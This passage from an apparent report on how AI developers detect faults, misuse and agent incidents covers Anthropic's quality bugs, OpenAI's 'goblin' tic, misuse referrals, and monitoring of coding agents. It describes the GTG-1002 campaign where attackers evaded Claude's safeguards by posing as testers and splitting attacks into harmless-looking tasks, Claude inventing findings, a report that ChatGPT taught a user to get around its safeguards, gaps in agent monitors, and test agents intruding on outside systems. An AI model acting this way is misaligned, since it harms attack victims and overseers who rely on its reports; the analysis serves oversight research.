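Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. The detection latency for the first fault was therefore at most 30 days and probably more than two weeks. Anthropic described the fault on its status page on September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), and the fix did not reach all of the company's own platform until September 16.

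The Opus models recovered sooner. In its first notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic said the decline in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. But the nonsensical tokens continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a full release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries changes on a small "canary" group of users. These checks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a syntax error may correct it at the next step and still complete the task.

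A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. Suppose Sonnet 4 solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks normally and 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of the tasks go to those servers, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. By the formula used earlier to compare two versions of a model, detecting that drop takes about five million tasks before the change and five million after. If 16% of the tasks went to the wrong servers, as at the peak, about 13,000 before and 13,000 after would be enough. Testing the two kinds of server separately would take about 350 tasks on each.

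Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not simply open the affected conversations to reproduce the bugs.

Users' complaints contradicted each other. If a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go to the same server, so some people had serious problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

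Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy, and it added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes an outside engineer, Mike Hearn, who objected that the plan relied on more evaluations when the compiler bug called for ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. The failure depended on batch size and configuration, so a unit test would have caught it only if it covered the right combination.

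### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Users complained again in March 2026, mostly about Claude Code. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the models.

| Change | Effect | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Less thinking before each answer | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
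| Deletion of old reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Word limits on replies | Worse code | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The first change, which made medium effort the default in Claude Code, was deliberate. Claude Code had sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen, and Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. A message in the product told users about the new default, and they soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people didn't change it. The 34 days were therefore mostly the time Anthropic took to change its mind.

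The second was a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use in later steps. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming the session cheaper. Instead, the software deleted it again on every later turn. Human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

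The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it reliably would take about 3,800 independent tasks with each version of the instructions.

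Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, so it noticed the complaints quickly. It published its explanation 50 days after the first change. Meanwhile, users gathered their own evidence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 session files and concluded that Claude Code used to read several files before an edit but now edited first. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of her analysis. Posting as bcherny on the discussion site Hacker News, he explained that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, which could make it look as if the model was reasoning less in the files.

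Laurenzo dated the start of the shift to late February, before any of the three changes. If she was right, Anthropic's account is incomplete. Cherny did mention an earlier change in February that let the model decide how long to think. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), her reported symptoms closely match the three causes, though Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims.

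Many users were angry that Anthropic had at first implied nothing was wrong. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, called the month's wait "crummy". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes another executive who wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it was investigating, even before it knew the cause.

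The changes Anthropic promised in 2025 seem to have helped only a little. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems that run the models were working properly, perhaps thanks to its newer evaluations. But the faults were in Claude Code, and once again neither evaluations nor staff use reproduced them at first. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

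This time Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version and to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable. The company is also improving its automated code reviewer. Given the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug in the change that had introduced it, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one bug that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how many new bugs the reviewer would catch.

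### Where the goblins came from

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The numbers did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause.

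The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, whose system card (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*) is dated March 5, 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported finding the words in over half of their conversations. OpenAI looked again and compared the personalities ChatGPT users can choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

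OpenAI did not publish the underlying rate. If there were 300 mentions in a million responses, they would divide like this:

| Personality | Responses | Mentions of "goblin" | Mentions per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 200 | 800 |
| All others | 975,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 300 | 30 |

Mentions are about 80 times as frequent under Nerdy as under the other personalities, whatever the total number of mentions, so an average of 30 describes neither group. The average also changes little when the rate changes in a small group. If Nerdy had started at the same rate as the other personalities, a tenfold increase there would have raised the average by only 22.5%.

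OpenAI's chart of the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 shows the same contrast between personalities. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality and by 64% under the default one, and fell under Efficient and Professional, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*.

The split led OpenAI to examine the Nerdy personality, which it had trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for replies that score well. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favor replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" over replies to the same problem without them. The habit spread to replies written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI also reused some of the model's own replies as training examples, which probably reinforced the habit.

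OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. The company added an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on April 28, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

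OpenAI measured the increase within a month of GPT-5.1's release, although it says the habit may have started earlier. Finding the cause took between three and six months.

A judge that reads one conversation at a time would probably have missed this fault, since one "little goblin" is harmless. A verbal tic is visible only when conversations are compared, so *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) requires repeated observations in similar contexts before calling an expression a tic. Counting words across traffic can provide those observations without anyone reading a conversation, but someone has to choose which words to count. The count also needs checking, because OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

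Splitting traffic into groups adds false alarms, just as tracking many behaviors does. Ten models, three kinds of chip and eight personalities make 240 groups, and if each is tested at the 5% significance level, about 12 would raise an alarm by chance.

### Complaints as a detector

Willison notes that complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded, so a developer has some reason to wait for more evidence.

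Suppose a service has a million users a week, and 1% of them complain about quality even when nothing is wrong. Suppose also that this total of 10,000 complaints normally varies by about 1,000 from week to week. If a fault affects 0.8% of users and 5% of those complain about it, the extra 400 complaints will be too few to distinguish from that variation. If the fault spreads to 16% of users, it adds 8,000 complaints, which is easy to notice. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 adds one complaint every two weeks.

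Sorting the complaints by server would make the 0.8% fault easy to see. If all the affected users were on servers that normally account for 80 complaints a week, that number would rise to 480.

OpenAI built a system for this kind of sorting in October 2025, after complaints about Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation, which the Codex team began even though its own use and main product metrics showed no problem. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It found slightly worse performance on some older hardware. It also found a bug with a distinctive symptom, in which the model switched languages mid-sentence, that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large fault that explained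 the complaints.

It also missed one that began on October 1, when Codex started removing settings that tell other programs where to find software libraries. This made some numerical work much slower on particular setups. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, outside developer johnzfitch describes reporting the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the first affected release. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. The programs usually still ran, so users noticed the slowness but had no error message to report.

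Feedback buttons also avoid part of the privacy problem, because the user chooses to share the conversation. When people complained that Claude Code was rushing its work, Cherny asked for the IDs of their feedback reports. After reading five transcripts from one user, he ruled out the lower effort setting as the cause. He found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, and he suggested a temporary workaround. Five transcripts were enough to narrow down the problem because the user had already picked out the bad conversations.

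But users can report only what they notice. One developer quoted by InfoQ points out that in automated work, a drop in quality may not show until several tasks later. People also won't complain about a fault they enjoy, so AI judges that search for unhappy users can also miss such faults.

### What the delays imply for rarer faults

None of these faults was as rare as a one-in-100,000 behavior. Even at the start, the misrouting affected 800 in 100,000 requests. A detector that caught 80% of degraded answers in a sample of 100,000 responses a day would have flagged the first one after about two minutes on average. Almost all of Anthropic's delay therefore came from recognizing that something was wrong, and a larger sample alone would not have fixed that.

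When a fault is rarer, the wait for cases to occur adds to that delay. At a rate of one in a million, the same detector would take 12.5 days to flag the first case, and complaints would probably never rise enough to prompt an investigation. A dramatic symptom can make up for rarity, since a single report of deleted files may get more attention than thousands of slightly worse answers.

These cases cannot show how often monitoring fails, because developers seldom report the faults they catch early. Suppose a developer introduces 100 faults in a year and catches 95 of them before users complain. If it reports only the other five, the public will see only faults that monitoring missed.

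## Detecting and reporting misuse

People who deliberately misuse a model will not report themselves, so the developer has to find them, then decide whether to close their accounts, warn a victim or call the police. The developer can fail at any of these steps, even if its detector works.

### From a flag to action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence on ChatGPT:

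1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.
2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behavior over time. They work in secure systems that limit what user data they can see.
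3. The reviewers dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. If the offense justifies a ban, OpenAI closes the account and may also close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators assess the most worrying cases using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult ones.
5. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

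For other kinds of misuse, such as hacking, a developer may also warn the victims and other companies, and sometimes publishes a report on the case. Some cases begin with a group of accounts instead of a single flag, as when Anthropic used Clio to find a spam network.

Each step loses some real cases. Suppose automated systems flag 80% of users planning violence, reviewers escalate 70% of those, and investigators refer half of the escalated cases. The police then learn of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%, of these users. A perfect detector would raise this only to 35%. Real detectors are not perfect, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT has sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

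Some types of misuse require more judgment from staff than others. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and software can recognize known images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. It is much harder to tell whether someone who writes about killing intends to do it. OpenAI made just over two police referrals a day in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

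Police also ask OpenAI for data about users they are already investigating. OpenAI received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. Governments initiate these requests, so the increase is not evidence that OpenAI's monitoring improved.

### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

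The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

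A classifier that checks one exchange at a time is poorly suited to catching this kind of attack. According to Anthropic, the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. Account-level monitoring can detect that pace even if every request looks harmless.

The inquiry took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some of the group's accounts may have kept working for part of that time. The company notified affected organizations "as appropriate", along with authorities and industry partners. It told the public on November 13, about two months after detection. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

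Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took. It says only that the hackers' cover story let them avoid notice for long enough to launch the campaign. Even a short delay could have mattered. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness and exploit it. In another, it took two to six hours to extract a database and sort the contents. These examples leave out some stages of an intrusion, but they suggest that the group could have stolen data from several targets within a few days.

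Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticized the lack of indicators of compromise, details such as network addresses that other organizations can search for in their own records. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refuse or fail for other users.

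The report supports some of this skepticism. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Anthropic based the 80% to 90% estimate on request volumes and patterns of activity that it has not published, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The campaign is good evidence that an attacker can hide a large operation in harmless-looking requests, but weaker evidence of how much Claude did unaided.

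### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent conversations but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, that user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) puts the number of injured at about 25.

| Date | What happened |
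|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system flagged the account; staff reviewed it, banned it and decided against a police referral |
| February 10, 2026 | The shooting |
| February 11 | OpenAI met provincial officials, as already planned, and did not mention the account |
| February 12 | OpenAI asked the province for a police contact |
| February 20 | News outlets reported the ban and OpenAI's explanation |
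| February 26 | OpenAI told the federal government that it would refer the same account under its current criteria |
| March 5 | Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reconsider a year of flagged messages |

The provincial government provided the dates of the meeting and the request for a contact, according to SeekYourSounds. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

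In this case the detector worked, and the eight-month gap followed a human decision. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarized in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, found that the user had described gun violence over several days. Some employees thought the messages might signal real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to.

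OpenAI's threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to the AI minister that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning (O’Leary, 2026). She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases.

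O'Leary dated this change to "several months ago", which probably places it before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date. If the change did come first, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. According to the letter, the company would refer the account if it discovered it today, but the letter does not mention a review of older cases. Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a review in March. Engadget could not establish whether OpenAI had agreed to it (*Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*, 2026). The company did agree to include Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in the review of high-risk cases.

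The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it found a second account only after the shooter's name became public. The company promised to improve this system and to periodically assess the thresholds of its violence detectors. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact, which Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reported on the day of the letter.

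The case may involve a model failure as well as misuse. In September, an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California the same month for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). By then, victims' families had filed seven lawsuits, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologized.

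### The privacy case against reporting more

OpenAI argued in February that reporting too many users would itself cause harm, because an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. It also cited privacy, a concern many users share. After OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats against others, Futurism covered the angry reaction in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Fear of the police may also stop people from describing violent thoughts to a chatbot that could urge them to get help.

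The problem is worse because so few users plan attacks. Suppose that 900 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users are planning one. If OpenAI referred 80% of them and one in 100,000 of everyone else, the police would receive 720 correct referrals and about 9,000 mistaken ones. OpenAI actually makes just over 200 referrals a quarter, or about one for every 4.5 million users, so its reviewers must be far more selective than in this example. As a result, they may dismiss people who later carry out attacks.

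OpenAI nevertheless reports far more cases than it once did. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, it used to refer about 15 to 30 a year. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to more than 800 a year, at least 27 times as many. Looser criteria, better detection and more users could all have contributed, but OpenAI has not published the information needed to separate their effects. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

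One referral shows how hard it is to judge whether such a report was right. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had spent about two months telling ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son and attack others. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. According to *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*, a Turkish version of a BBC report, police arrested the man on June 19, 2026, three days after the file reached the state force. They believed he planned to kill the boy the next day. They found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances in his home.

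A man arrested on suspicion of using ChatGPT to plan his son's murder spent 54 days in custody before delays in the investigation led to his release. Prosecutors had not charged him when Daily Pakistan published *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT*. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI cites the case as an example of referrals disrupting violent plans. The referral may have saved a child's life, but it is also possible that the man was jailed for things he never meant to do.

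The precision of referrals is very hard to measure because once the police intervene, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Cases that a company does not refer are easier to assess, but only if the outcome becomes known. The Journal also described a Texas teenager who used ChatGPT for hours at a time to role-play shooting up his school and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI did not report him, and employees knew of no later violence, though that does not settle whether the decision was reasonable.

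### What the threat reports leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on hackers, scammers and propagandists who have used their models. The reports help other companies recognize the same methods. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that approached American men in their 40s who worked in medicine by replying to their social media posts about golf. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces banned accounts to a supposed research institute whose website carried copied academic work.

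A company's misuse reports cover cases that it found, finished investigating and chose to publish. Few reports say how long the activity lasted before detection, how much misuse the company found in total, or which cases it learned of only from outsiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, or about two a month, but not those the company failed to disrupt. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026* covers many more groups than its report on GTG-1002, and a catalog entry for the 2026 report lists 37 group labels. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

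Google's January 2025 study, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, examined how government-backed groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini. It concentrated on groups that Google's analysts already tracked, so it could provide little information about attackers the analysts didn't know about.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised to include examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

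### Why a count of bans cannot give coverage

Even complete figures for bans would not show a company's coverage, because they exclude the cases it missed. A company that correctly bans 1,000 accounts for planning cyberattacks has 91% coverage if there were 1,100 such accounts, but 1% if there were 100,000. The figures would also include mistaken bans and could count a person with several accounts more than once.

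Changes in the number of bans over time are just as ambiguous. The number would double if either misuse or coverage doubled while the other stayed the same. It could also fall because attackers had learned to avoid detection.

A developer can estimate the total number of misuse cases, including undetected ones, by comparing two detectors, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one detector finds 200 real cases, another finds 150, and 30 of these cases are found by both. The first detector found 30 of the second's 150 cases, or 20%. If the two work independently, the first probably found about 20% of all cases, which puts the total at about 200 / 0.2, or 1,000. Together they found 320 cases, or about 32% of the estimated total.

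Independence is a strong assumption here, because an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking pieces may fool both detectors, while both catch a careless one. This increases the overlap, so the estimated total is too low and the estimated coverage too high. The developer could also hire testers to imitate attackers and count how many it catches. That would measure recall only for the methods the testers know, and real attackers may use others. None of the published threat reports described above includes either estimate.

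### Legal deadlines for serious incidents

New laws require developers to report some incidents to governments. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply to developers of the most advanced models. The EU AI Act also requires reports from developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting.

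| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident, such as death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers that risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
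| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | No specific starting point | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
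| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days | Same as above |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days | Same |

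The American laws would probably not have covered either of the two cases above, even if they had been in force. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through certain dangerous uses or actions of a model. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed or seriously injured fewer people than that, and Anthropic has not reported damage on that scale from GTG-1002. Under the EU code, an espionage campaign like GTG-1002 could count as a serious cybersecurity breach and require a report within five days.

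None of these rules sets a general standard for when a company must warn the police about a user who might become violent. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online safety law.

The deadlines also don't speed up detection, because almost all of them run from when the developer learns of the incident. If a developer takes 90 days to notice an incident, the government may not hear of it until day 105 under a 15-day deadline, or day 93 under a 72-hour one. A developer that monitors less will also find fewer incidents to report. New York's "reason to believe" standard makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a firm conclusion, but it still depends on the developer having noticed something.

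The reports could at least help measure how long incidents go undiscovered. California's reporting form has to include the date of the incident, and the state could calculate the delay if it also asked for the date of discovery. The public will see less, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027.

### Reports from outside researchers

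Outsiders sometimes find a flaw before the developer does. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, and a network of outside experts who test its models. Researchers can also contact a company privately before publishing, as the team that attacked a copy of Clio did with Anthropic. These channels work best for flaws that the developer can reproduce, such as a prompt that reliably gets around a safeguard. A researcher who sees a strange reply once may be unable to reproduce it, and only the developer can search its traffic for other cases.

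Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California under SB 53. They can also submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose entry on Tumbler Ridge includes a copy of O'Leary's letter. An entry in the database does not oblige the developer to investigate.

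## How long agent incidents went unnoticed in 2026

Unlike in the misuse cases above, an agent can harm outsiders without anyone intending it, because it acts on other computer systems as well as writing text. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI recognized that its own agents were behind one of these attacks nine days after the attack's peak began. Anthropic took at least about three months to find the earliest attack by its agents.

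### What changes when a model acts

A chatbot's failure usually appears in a single reply, which a classifier or AI judge can check. An agent may take hundreds of steps in one session, such as opening files, running commands or contacting websites, and each step can look harmless on its own. For example, deleting a folder is routine if the user asked for it but a serious fault if the agent misread an instruction 80 steps earlier. To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs the instructions, actions and results together.

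Checking every step separately also multiplies false alarms. If a session has 200 steps and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, it will flag about 18% of harmless sessions, assuming its errors are independent. Judging each session once as a whole avoids this, but the judge has to read a much longer text.

A review at the end of a session also comes after the damage. If an agent deletes the wrong files one hour into a six-hour session, and a monitor reviews the session 30 minutes after it ends, the developer learns of the deletion five and a half hours after it happened. To prevent the deletion, the monitor would have to check each action before the agent carried it out.

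### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI has published figures for a monitor that reviews the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). It reads the messages, the agent's reasoning, and its actions and their results, then assigns a category and a severity level. People see only the sessions that look suspicious.

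Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as a model coherently pursuing hidden aims. OpenAI used the findings to change its safeguards and the agents' standing instructions. One change reduced one type of incident but did not eliminate it.

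A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, which a small team can investigate. If there were 20 million sessions in total, the monitor raised a moderate alert for one in every 20,000. The rate of real faults was lower, because many of the alerts came from tests.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups. Out of 20 million sessions, that could be up to 20,000, and agents in unusual setups may not behave like the rest. For the other 99.9%, coverage equals the monitor's recall, the share of cases it catches, because it reads every session. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real use.

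OpenAI does report that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others that they had not. This is encouraging, but it measures recall only for cases that a person noticed and chose to report. Those are probably the most conspicuous ones, which a monitor is also most likely to catch. Suppose there were 1,000 real cases:

| Kind of case | Real cases | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor |
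|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Subtle | 900 | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 190 |

The monitor in this example flags all 20 reported cases, but its overall recall is only 19%. Having fewer reports would also make recall for conspicuous cases like these less certain. If employees reported only five and the monitor flagged them all, its recall for such cases could still be as low as 55% (the lower 95% confidence limit).

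How much the absence of alerts at the highest level shows also depends on the monitor's recall. By the rule of three, finding none in 20 million sessions puts the rate below 1.5 in ten million if the monitor would have caught every case. If it would have caught only one in ten, the bound rises to 1.5 in a million. OpenAI's monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several ways.

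### From act to disclosure

The 99.9% figure describes coding agents at work inside OpenAI, whereas the incidents that became public that summer and autumn arose in tests. The dates for the incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, are in Australian time. It was June 18 in the United States when the incident took place.

| Incident | Where it arose | Act | Developer found out | Those affected were told | Public disclosure | Who noticed first |
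|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Internal test | July 8–13, with the peak from July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare's statistics portal | Internal test | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Claude at three organizations | Tests with an outside company | From April | July 24 | July 27, though one could not be reached | July 30 | Anthropic, in a later review |
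| Gemini at three companies | Tests by the same outside company | May | By late July | No date published | September 18 | Unclear |

The next table shows the delays calculated from these dates. The Hugging Face delay starts on July 11, when the peak of the attack began, and the Claude delay starts with the earliest incident. Anthropic and Google give only the month of the act, so their figures are ranges or limits.

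| Incident | Act to discovery by the developer | Discovery to notice | Act to disclosure by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Claude | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Gemini | At most about 90 days | Unknown | 110 to 140 days |

### How OpenAI recognized its own agents

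Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and stopped the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a notice on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on July 13, Hugging Face had detected it by about July 11.

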